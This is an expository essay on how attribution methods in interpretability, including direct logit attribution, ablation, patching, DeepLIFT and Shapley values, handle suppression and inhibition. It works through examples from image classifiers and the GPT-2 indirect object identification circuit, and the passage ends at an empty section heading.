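# How neural networks answer by suppressing candidates, and why attribution methods misread it

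## How a model's output adds up and how attribution divides the credit

Attribution divides the credit for a neural network's output among the parts of the network or of its input. Researchers use it to work out which parts of a large model produced a particular answer. In a language model, some parts raise the score of the word the model predicts. Others lower the scores of competing words, and a few lower the score of the predicted word itself. Attribution methods mostly handle the increases, but they often miss the decreases or give them the wrong size or sign, which can lead to a mistaken account of how the model reached its answer.

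### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position predicts the next token. For each position it keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original encoding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

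Two kinds of component do the writing. An attention head carries information from earlier positions to the current one, and Elhage and colleagues showed that its work splits into two separable parts. The query-key part (QK) compares the current position with each position up to and including it and produces attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The output-value part (OV) determines what the head writes for a given amount of attention. The head's output is

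o(head) = sum over positions j of A(j) × x(j) × W(OV)

where A(j) is the attention weight on position j, x(j) is the stream at that position, and W(OV) is a matrix of learned weights. The second kind of component, the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which multiplies a fixed vector by its own activation and adds the product to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research rests, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and 3,072 neurons, and a stream 768 numbers wide.

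After the last layer the model rescales the stream, a step known as normalisation, and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a score for every token, its logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

probability(w) = exp(logit(w)) / sum over all tokens v of exp(logit(v))

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. A token's probability can therefore rise while its logit stays the same if other logits fall.

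Since the stream is a sum, and multiplication by the unembedding matrix preserves sums, each logit is a sum as well:

logit(w) = [o(1) + o(2) + … + o(n)] · u(w) / s

Here o(c) is the vector that component c wrote at the final position (the original encoding counts as one of the terms), u(w) is the unembedding vector of token w, and s is the normalisation scale. The formula is accurate for one finished run of the model. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the stream is additive but not linear in any very useful sense, because when one component's output changes, every later layer applies nonlinear functions to the altered stream and computes something new. The sum therefore shows what each component added in that run, but not what would have happened without that component.

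### Reading credit off the sum

The simplest attribution method takes the sum at face value. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out its standard form, direct logit attribution, which with the normalisation scale written in is

DLA(c, w) = o(c) · u(w) / s

To explain why the model preferred one token to another, researchers replace u(w) with u(answer) − u(rival), which gives the component's share of the logit difference. The method treats s as a constant, although s depends on the whole stream. This matters little when describing a finished run. In a worked example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the shares added up to within 0.04 of the true logit difference of 4.31.

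Contributions can be positive or negative, and they cancel on a large scale. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) divided the logit of the predicted token among single neurons and attention channels in eighteen models. The negative contributions, which push away from that token, totalled a median of seven times the net. Accounting for one prediction took between 3,000 and 200,000 components when they were counted by absolute size, but only dozens when they were measured against the net. Oskin regards most of the negative contributions as a by-product of layers carrying the residual stream forward and keeping it organised. If that is right, a large negative total is weak evidence that a model is suppressing anything in particular.

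The choice of what to measure matters as much as the signs. A single logit has no natural zero, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference between the answer and a rival, which is unaffected by components that raise both equally. But a component can score well on this measure by either raising the answer or lowering the rival, so they advise checking the separate logits too. The log-probability of the answer is ambiguous in a similar way, because it also rises when other leading logits fall.

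### Removing and replacing components

The other family of methods interferes with the model. In ablation, an experimenter replaces a component's output with some value a and runs the rest of the model again:

ablation effect(c) = M(run with o(c) replaced by a) − M(original run)

*M* is the chosen measure, often the logit difference. A negative result means the component had been helping, and a positive result means it had been working against the answer. In zero ablation, the replacement *a* is a vector of zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They used mean ablation, in which *a* is the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across the prompts and keeps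 what they share. In resample ablation, *a* is the component's output from a run on another prompt.

The choice of replacement value can determine the result. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested a set of heads in Qwen3-4B by replacing the outputs of all the other heads at the final position. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, keeping the chosen heads worked no better than keeping a random set of the same size or keeping none. When they were averages over closely matched prompts, the results for the sets differed clearly.

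Activation patching makes the matching explicit. The experimenter picks two prompts, x and x′, that differ in one respect, and moves a component's value from one run into the other:

patching effect(c) = M(x, with o(c) set to its value on x′) − M(x)

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Moving activations between the two locates the components that handle the landmark. Components that only mark the sentence as English, or the answer as a place, behave the same on both prompts, so this method doesn't pick them out. Moving a value from an altered prompt into the original run uses the same arithmetic as resample ablation and tests whether the component is necessary. Moving a value from the original run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads alone would produce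 the answer, replacing one head's value in the original run leaves the answer unchanged, but restoring one head's value in the altered run is enough to bring the answer back.

Patching needs a fresh run for every component, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, the rate at which M changes as a component's output changes:

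estimate(c) = [o(c) on x′ − o(c) on x] · (gradient of M with respect to o(c), taken on x)

Estimating the effects of all components together takes two forward runs and one backward run. Kramár and colleagues then rank components by the absolute size of the estimate, so a head that promotes the answer and an equally strong head that opposes it get the same rank.

### Direct and total effect

These methods measure different quantities. McGrath and colleagues distinguish total effects from direct effects, a distinction borrowed from the study of causation. The total effect of changing a component is the change in output once every later component has reacted. The direct effect is the change in output when all other components stay at their original values, so that only the component's own path to the output carries the difference. Ablation and patching measure total effects. Direct logit attribution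 measures the direct effect, but with the opposite sign, because it scores a component's presence while ablation scores its removal. A plain gradient follows every route, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) observes, so isolating the direct part requires controlling which routes the gradient takes on the backward pass. Wang and colleagues devised path patching for a similar purpose. It changes a component's value only along chosen paths.

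Total effects don't always add up to the output logit, as direct effects do. Suppose head A adds 1 to the answer's logit, and a later head B, responding to what A wrote, adds 2. The direct effects add up to the 3 logits in the output. A's total effect is 3 because it includes B's response, and B's is 2, so the total effects add up to 5. A component's total effect can also be smaller than its direct effect, because later components sometimes compensate when it is removed, which is called self-repair.

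Gao and Gao report both quantities for one task. They gave Qwen3-4B a list of sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as foo or bar according to its class, and had it label a new sentence. "Reader" heads in layers 21 to 29 of the model's 36 collect the matching labels, and attention heads in the last six layers write most of the answer. When they flipped a class in the prompt, the correct label's lead over the other fell by 1.33 nats (one nat is a difference of one in natural-log probability). Direct accounting attributed 1.12 nats of the fall to attention in the last six layers and 0.36, about a quarter, to the readers' layers, with late MLP layers pushing 0.25 the other way. In a patching experiment on shorter prompts, twenty readers carried 1.08 nats of a 1.80-nat change, or sixty percent. Both results are correct, and they differ because direct accounting credits whichever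 component wrote last, while patching credits the source of what it wrote.

### Selection and elimination

Suppose a model is choosing among Rome, Paris and Berlin, all three logits start at 0, and the answer is Rome. The model can reach this answer by selection, where a component raises Rome's logit by 3 and the logits become (3, 0, 0). It can also reach it by elimination, where components lower the logits of Paris and Berlin by 3 each and leave Rome's unchanged, giving (0, −3, −3). Softmax gives Rome a probability of exp(3) / (exp(3) + 2) in the first case and 1 / (1 + 2 exp(−3)) in the second, both of which equal 0.909.

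The agreement is exact because the two sets of logits differ by a constant. Other measures don't distinguish them either. Rome leads Paris by 3 in both, and subtracting the average of the three logits turns both sets into (2, −1, −1). We therefore can't tell from the output for these three candidates which route the model took, and have to examine the mechanism instead.

The probabilities are different with a real vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,254 besides the three cities. If those others stay at a logit of 0 throughout, the probabilities are as follows.

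| What the components do | Rome | Paris and Berlin | Probability of Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| Raise Rome by 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Lower Paris and Berlin by 3 | 0 | −3 | 0.00002 |
| Raise all three by 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.332 |
| Raise all three by 15, then Rome by 3 | 18 | 15 | 0.909 |
| Raise all three by 15, then lower Paris and Berlin by 3 | 15 | 12 | 0.897 |

If every token in the vocabulary starts with the same logit, lowering two of Rome's rivals barely helps. Even if their logits fell without limit, Rome's probability would be only 1 in 50,255. Elimination works only after something has raised all the candidates well above the rest of the vocabulary, and then it works almost as well as raising the right answer directly. So a claim that a model answers by elimination needs evidence that some components raise the candidates and that later components lower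 the wrong ones.

The output can't show whether a model eliminated candidates, even though the last two rows of the table have different outputs when the rest of the vocabulary is held fixed. Raising all three cities by 12 and then Rome by another 3 also ends at 15, 12 and 12, without any elimination. All 50,257 logits are then the same as in the last row, where elimination did occur.

Within a model's layers, too, a token can fall in rank without being suppressed. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) considered three ways a token might reach the top: promotion, elimination of others, or a mixture. They examined cases in which an MLP layer displaced the top-ranked token, and recorded the scores that the layer's ten largest contributions gave that token. The mean score was +0.1 in a 24-layer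 GPT-2 and −0.01 in a second model. On average, these contributions hardly lowered the token's score, so its apparent elimination was mostly other tokens overtaking it. However, some individual contributions were strongly negative, down to −3.6 in GPT-2, and the study did not score attention heads, which make up most of the known suppressors.

### Three things called suppression

Writers use "suppression" for three different events, and attribution methods treat them differently. In one, a component lowers a rival's logit. Direct attribution to the answer's logit gives the component no credit for this, while attribution to the logit difference gives it a positive share, as if it had raised the answer. In another, a component lowers the answer's own logit, as some heads reliably do, and its share is negative on both measures.

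The same component can suppress the correct answer on one prompt and a rival on another. Gao and Gao found about two dozen "brake" heads in Qwen3-4B that write against whichever label appeared most recently in the prompt. When there are two labels, such a head lowers the correct one if it appeared last and the rival otherwise. Its average share of the credit over many prompts is therefore a poor guide to its effect on any one of them.

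In the remaining sense of suppression, a head has little direct effect on the logits but changes another head's query so that the second head stops attending to a candidate. Wang and colleagues found some heads of this kind in GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model must choose between two names. Suppose a copying head raises each name's logit by 4 times the attention it gives that name. If it divides its attention evenly between Mary and John, each gains 2. If an earlier head blocks its attention to John and the freed attention goes to Mary, Mary gains 4 and John gains nothing. The logit difference rises from 0 to 4, although no component contributed negatively to John's logit. Direct logit attribution credits all 4 to the copying head and none to the blocking head.

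## Inputs that cancel: the problem before language models, from 2014

Attribution methods had trouble with subtraction before anyone applied them to transformers. The early work concerned a model's inputs, such as pixels or medical measurements, and the trouble already appears with two inputs and a linear model. Suppose a model has to recover a target z from two measurements:

x1 = z + n

x2 = n

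Here n is noise unrelated to z. On its own, x2 predicts the target no better than chance. Yet the best linear model is x1 − x2, which equals z exactly, so x2 gets as large a weight as x1, with the opposite sign. If x1 contained twice as much of the noise (z + 2n), the best model would be x1 − 2x2, and x2 would have the larger weight.

Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable. It suppresses noise in another input, whereas a suppressing component in a language model suppresses an answer. Stefan Haufe and colleagues used such examples in a 2014 paper on brain imaging to show that a linear model's weights can mislead people who read them as explanations. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A blood marker reveals a disease, and its normal level differs between the sexes, but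 the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex makes better diagnoses. But a clinician who learns that sex was important to the model may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

### Whether a suppressor variable is important

Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. By this rule x2 is unimportant, and a method that credits it is wrong. They tested many methods on synthetic images of 8 by 8 pixels. The right half of each image contained no information about the class, but its noise helped a classifier remove noise from the left half. They scored each method on how well it separated informative pixels from the rest, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures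 the loss in performance, levelled off at about 0.6. So did LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Methods based on the covariance between each feature and the model's output came close to 1.

In the two-input example, the covariance of x2 with the model's output x1 − x2 is the covariance of n with z, which is zero. But shuffling x2 turns the prediction into z + n − n′, where n′ is noise from another case, and the mean squared error rises from zero to twice the variance of n. Replacing x2 with 0, the equivalent of zero ablation, raises the error from zero to the variance of n. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar two-input problem. In that problem, gradients, LIME, permutation importance and SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor variable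 whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which average what a feature adds over every order in which the features could be added. The methods that assign the suppressor variable exactly zero importance all use the correlations in the training data.

But removing x2 does make the model worse, so in another sense it is important. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right kind of attribution depends on its use. It compares two versions of Shapley values. The interventional version breaks the links between features and credits only those the model uses. The observational version keeps the links, so credit spreads to correlated features. The interventional version worked better for rejected loan applicants who wanted to know what to change, because resetting the features it ranked highest lowered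 the predicted risk of default much faster. The observational version was better at finding which of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, recovering more of the 40 true causes.

The 2023 formulas give x2 credit under both versions, so neither settles its case. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) explains why keeping the correlations doesn't help. In its example, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Without the noise, a reading of 125 fits a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate or a diabetic who ate none. At a given glucose reading, then, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, so observational Shapley values give carbohydrate a negative score. A reader could mistake that score for evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

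Martin and Haufe's remedy is to calculate what would happen if the other features were set from outside, not merely observed. Carbohydrate then scores zero, but the calculation requires knowing what causes what. They also reject the simpler remedy of testing each feature alone, because some features are informative only together. (Their printed example, the product of two variables that are 0 or 1, doesn't show this, since each variable alone predicts the product to some degree. The product of two variables that are −1 or +1 does.)

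The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Someone studying the disease should ignore x2, but someone studying the model can't, because the model depends on it. Research on the components of language models is the second kind of study, so a component that only cancels noise should be credited. The sign of its contribution is still easy to misread. The weight on x2 is negative, but a high x2 is not evidence of a low z. Similarly, a component with a negative contribution may be removing something another component added rather than opposing the answer.

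It isn't clear that attributions in deep networks track either kind of importance. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using images in which a translucent watermark appeared mostly on dogs, equally often on both, or never. Five popular attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three cases. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the scores, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2 to 3 percent. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores, and keeping them might have separated the cases better.

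### Signals that cancel inside a neuron

Nonlinear networks add a further problem, because one input can determine whether another has any effect. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a small network:

h = i1 − i2

r = ReLU(h)

o = i1 − r

ReLU, a function common in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output *o* is always the smaller of the two inputs. If i1 = 3 and i2 = 2, then h and r are both 1 and *o* is 2.

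Gradient times input, a standard attribution method, multiplies each input by its gradient. Input i1 affects the output directly at a rate of +1 and through r at a rate of −1, so its gradient is 0. Input i2 acts only through r, where two minus signs give a gradient of +1. The method therefore credits i1 with 3 × 0 = 0 and i2 with 2 × 1 = 2. This is accurate for tiny changes, since nudging the larger input doesn't affect the minimum. But setting i1 to 0 would reduce the output to 0, so the output depends on i1 too. Gradients fail in related ways inside transformers.

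Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, measures changes from a reference input, here 0 for both inputs. Its basic rule for nonlinear neurons, Rescale, passes credit back in proportion to the ratio of the neuron's output change to its input change. That ratio is 1 here, so the result is again 0 and 2. Their other rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive part P of the neuron's input from the negative part N. Each part's credit is the average of its effect when it comes first and its effect when the other part is already there. With P = 3, N = −2 and f standing for ReLU:

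credit(P) = ½[f(P) − f(0)] + ½[f(P + N) − f(N)] = ½(3 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 2

credit(N) = ½[f(N) − f(0)] + ½[f(P + N) − f(P)] = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 3) = −1

So i1 contributes 2 to r and i2 contributes −1. Because the output subtracts r, i1's credit is 3 − 2 = 1 and i2's is 0 − (−1) = 1. These equal credits add up to the output of 2.

Other methods remove the evidence of inhibition. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two ways of producing heatmaps for image models, pass a signal backwards from the output and set it to zero at any ReLU where it is negative. In this example the signal that reaches r is −1, so they discard it. Only the direct route from i1 remains, and i2, which raises the output by inhibiting an inhibitor, gets nothing. Any input that lowers the output through a later neuron is lost in the same way. An input can get a negative score only if the subtraction happens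 before the first ReLU.

| Method | Credit to i1 | Credit to i2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation times input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Drop in output when the input is set to 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RevealCancel can produce spurious scores. Suppose a neuron responds only to the amount by which its total input exceeds 10, and it receives +12 and −4. The total is 8, so the neuron outputs zero and Rescale gives both inputs a score of zero. RevealCancel gives +1 to the positive input and −1 to the negative one. These scores reveal inhibition if the −4 is really inhibiting the neuron, but they are spurious if both signals are noise. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so choosing a rule requires some idea of what the neuron does.

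Shrikumar and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, RevealCancel was the best of the methods they compared at finding pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. They also trained a network to detect whether a DNA sequence contained two short patterns, a task that, like the minimum, depends on both inputs. Gradient times input and Rescale sometimes missed one of the patterns. RevealCancel fixed this when they applied it to the last part of the network, but applying it throughout added noise, so they kept Rescale for the early layers.

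### Images that excite and inhibit at once

One way to study what a neuron does is to find the images that activate it most. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt that inhibition can be studied the same way, by finding the images that push the neuron furthest below zero. First, ReLU turns every negative value into 0, so the difference between a slightly negative value and a very negative one has no effect on the rest of the network. Second, in later layers, the most inhibiting images seem to have no visible relation to the most exciting ones. In an experiment, people learned to predict one set from the other for the first layer but not for later ones.

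They looked instead for images that both strongly excite and strongly inhibit a neuron. They multiplied each activation in an earlier layer by its gradient, then added up the positive and negative products separately. If the totals are 6 and −6, the neuron's activation ends up near 0, as it does for a blank wall, where both totals are 0. But only in the first image did inhibition keep the neuron from firing. For a curve-detecting neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, some of these "tense" images contained a curve of the neuron's preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve in another.

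In other images the excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, so a heatmap couldn't separate them. For these, Hamblin and colleagues generated two new images, one optimised to reproduce the exciting part of the earlier layer's activity and the other to reproduce the inhibiting part. They also arranged the attributions of 10,000 images on a map to show the different ways images excite or inhibit one neuron.

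Large opposing totals can also appear when a network is counteracting interference rather than ruling something out. Networks can store more features than they have neurons, an arrangement known as superposition, and the features then interfere with one another. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With twelve hidden neurons, each number affected only its own output, but with fewer, numbers also excited and inhibited the outputs for other numbers. The inhibition here counteracts interference, as x2 did with the noise, but the attributions look the same as those of a network rejecting a lookalike.

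### Neurons that respond to what is absent

A tense image has to contain the inhibiting pattern, but a classifier may also benefit from a pattern being missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this case in terms of an intervention. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept, in a given input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation:

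activation(input with the concept) < activation(input without it)

A simple way to build such a neuron is to give it a negative connection from a detector of the concept and also give it a source of positive activation, such as another concept or a constant. As with elimination among candidate tokens, lowering the activation is useful only if something else raises it.

Suppose a model lowers its score for "Irish setter" when it detects the snout of a Sussex spaniel. Standard attribution explains the setter score on a photo of a setter, which contains no spaniel snout, so the method has no pixels to assign this effect to. Hesse and colleagues' non-target attribution also explains the setter score, but on photos of other classes. On a spaniel photo, the snout gets a negative attribution. They tested this on a small network trained to report whether an image contained a green pixel. For the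 "no green" output, standard attribution highlighted the red and blue pixels, while non-target attribution marked the green pixel as negative.

An encoded absence differs from elimination, in which a component lowers rivals that are already active. On the setter photo, the negative connection is inactive because there is no snout to trigger it. The encoded absence therefore describes how the model would respond to other inputs.

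To test larger models, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The patch was either random or one of those that activated the channel least. In the classifier VGG19, average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with random patches and to 0.94 with the least-activating ones. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 and 0.03, respectively. The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 channels tested in VGG19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50.

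These results partly answer Hamblin and colleagues' first doubt, since patterns found by minimising a channel do suppress it on images that would otherwise activate it. The second doubt remains. Hesse and colleagues show channels that respond to one dog breed and are inhibited by a similar breed, but they picked three patches by hand from eight candidates, and the full sets contained other concepts. The near-universal result is also less striking than it looks, because the definition covers any pattern that lowers a channel and the experiment selected the patches most likely to do so.

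The effect on the model's answers is a stronger test. Pasting in eight patches that inhibited the most important channel changed ResNet-50's prediction in 84 percent of images, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When Hesse and colleagues prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the figures fell to 8.2 percent for the inhibiting patches and 3.5 percent for the random ones. Inhibition from patches chosen for this one channel therefore has a real but modest effect, and most of the changed predictions in the first test depended on activations that rose.

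A feature's absence can matter more when the training data make it informative. Hesse and colleagues trained a model on photos of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion had one. A common remedy is to penalise the model during training if the patch receives credit for the "benign" score. Hesse and colleagues also penalised the patch's effect on the "malignant" score, which is called its non-target attribution.

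| Training | Accuracy with no patches | Accuracy with patches only on malignant images | Accuracy on those malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Penalty on "benign" score | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Penalty on both scores | 81% | 59% | 43% |

With the standard penalty, the model still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. The added penalty reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it. Accuracy on images without patches matched that of a model trained on unbiased data, but the model still missed more than half of the malignant lesions shown with patches. Non-target attribution roughly doubled the computation required for this two-class task, and the requirement grows with the number of classes. Hesse and colleagues suggest using it to find inhibition in language models, but they tested it only on image classifiers.

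## 2022: A model names a person by ruling out the repeated name

Researchers found inhibition in image classifiers by searching for images that trigger it. In language models, Wang and colleagues came across it while studying how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because "Mary" is the sentence's indirect object.

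The study used prompts generated from fifteen templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 percent of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The right name's average probability was only 49 percent, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. The study explains how the model chooses between the two names, which is only part of the prediction.

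A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that together carry out this procedure. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, but the steps are easier to follow in the order they happen. Below, Mary stands for the right name and John for the repeated one. Head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting from zero.

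### From the second John to the answer

The process starts at the second mention of John, where two duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend to the first mention and two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) attend to the token just after it, which is "went" in the example. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, induction heads normally make B more likely to come next. They rely on previous-token heads, here 2.2 and 4.11, which record at each position which token came before it. In this task, the duplicate-token and induction heads record at the second John where the first John was.

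Four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (the S stands for "subject"), then bring this record to the final position, where the model predicts the next token. They give the second John about half their attention on average. Their output feeds into the queries of later heads and makes those heads attend less to John.

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads' outputs carry two signals, the repeated name and the position of its first mention. To separate the signals, they replaced these outputs with ones from altered prompts, in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name or the name was random. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

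| Name signal | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results roughly fit a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here a correct signal counts as 1, a reversed one as −1 and a random name as 0. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the model preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position information in their output lowered the logit difference at least 88 percent as much as changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 percent of that effect.

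Three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, carry out the last step. From the final position, they give the right name 0.59 of their attention on average, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. Wang and colleagues also tested the heads' weights by passing names through each name mover's output-value matrix and on to the logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the choice between Mary and John depends on where they attend.

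Wang and colleagues took their replacement values from prompts with three different names, where nobody is the obvious recipient. Averages over ordinary task prompts would still have encoded that some name occurs twice, which would have hidden part of what the circuit does.

### Elimination through attention

The S-inhibition heads suppress John by redirecting the name movers' attention, and none of these steps directly lowers his logit. Because the softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, lowering John's attention score increases Mary's share. Suppose a name mover gives the two names equal scores and ignores all other words, so that each name gets half its attention. If the S-inhibition heads lower John's score by 3, Mary's share rises to 0.95, even though her score is unchanged.

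The candidates are the names the model could copy, and it rules out John before the name movers copy anything. When Wang and colleagues removed all four S-inhibition heads from the circuit, the logit difference between the two names fell to 0.24, close to a tie, which shows that both names are candidates.

With only two names, however, avoiding John and choosing Mary have the same effect on attention. The argument for elimination therefore depends on what the signal contains. The S-inhibition heads read mainly from the second John and pass on his name and position. Nothing that Wang and colleagues identified in the signal refers to Mary.

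Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, showed that the position signal is simple enough to control with one number. They split each S-inhibition head's output-value matrix into 64 parts, each writing along a single direction. They then replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one of these directions, which came from the model's weights and so contained no information about the prompt. Changing the multiple switched name mover 9.9 between avoiding the first name in the sentence and avoiding the second, whether or not that was the right name to avoid.

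The model's errors also fit this account. If the model discards repeated names, repeating Mary should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred John rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. When they mentioned John again in the same place instead, the share was 0.4 percent. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined 137 prompts that produce errors. Information about the object in the sentence can alter the output of the S-inhibition heads, and feeding only this altered signal into the name movers' queries made the circuit choose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

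### Heads that oppose the right name

Researchers commonly used ablation to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour. This works if all the important parts help and the rest of the model behaves the same when one of them is removed, but neither condition held in GPT-2 small.

The path patching that found the name movers also found heads 10.7 and 11.10. Replacing their direct contributions with values from the three-name prompts raised the logit difference, so in a normal run these heads reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. They attend to Mary much as the name movers do, but they lower that name's logit instead of raising it. For 98 percent of names, the name was among the five tokens these heads would lower most, compared with 12 percent for an average head.

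Removing heads from the circuit confirmed this. The logit difference was 3.13 with only head 11.10 removed, 3.27 with only head 10.7 removed and 4.07 with both removed. The last figure is higher than the full model's 3.56, so GPT-2 small contains parts that make its answer worse on this task.

The negative heads attend to Mary partly because the model has ruled out John. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traced the attention of one of them, head 11.10, to a signal from S-inhibition head 8.6. Ruling out John therefore directs attention to Mary in the heads that promote her name and in at least one head that suppresses it.

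Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. They also found that these heads lower the score of the correct next token when a random sequence repeats, so the behaviour isn't specific to names. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later showed that head 10.7 mostly lowers the scores of tokens that earlier layers already predict and that appear earlier in the text. They connect it to a 2022 study of induction heads, which described heads in large models that do the opposite of induction. They also point out that attribution methods will miss such heads if they look only for components that help.

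### Heads that take over

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed at once all three they had found. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, even though these heads write most of the answer.

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and repeated the path patching, they found that other heads had taken over. They kept the eight with the largest effects that didn't already belong to another group, and called them backup name movers. Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one tends to copy the first John, and one attends to the second John and lowers that name's score. Both negative heads lowered the right name's score less than before, and 10.7 began to raise it. The net loss was therefore small because the backup heads helped and the negative heads suppressed the right name less.

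Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model able to work with parts missing. Researchers studying self-repair have since looked for other causes.

Testing one group of heads at a time would be misleading here. Removing only the name movers suggests that they hardly matter, and the backup heads seem relatively unimportant until the name movers are weakened. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) confirmed this by removing the three groups of heads in 240 combinations, using 256 pairs of names in a single template. Removing the negative heads moved the model towards the right name, and the strongest interaction was between the name movers and the negative heads.

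These results also weakened the idea that a circuit is a fixed list of parts that researchers can verify by running it alone. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without any negative or backup heads, and its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, so comparing the two didn't reveal that anything was missing.

A stricter test compared the circuit with the full model after the same heads were removed from both. The results stayed close for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the results differed by as much as 3.09, so even the 26-head circuit is incomplete. The circuit also leaves the role of the MLP layers largely unexplained. Removing all of them except the first reversed the model's preference, giving a logit difference of −1.1.

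### Copying comes before suppression in training

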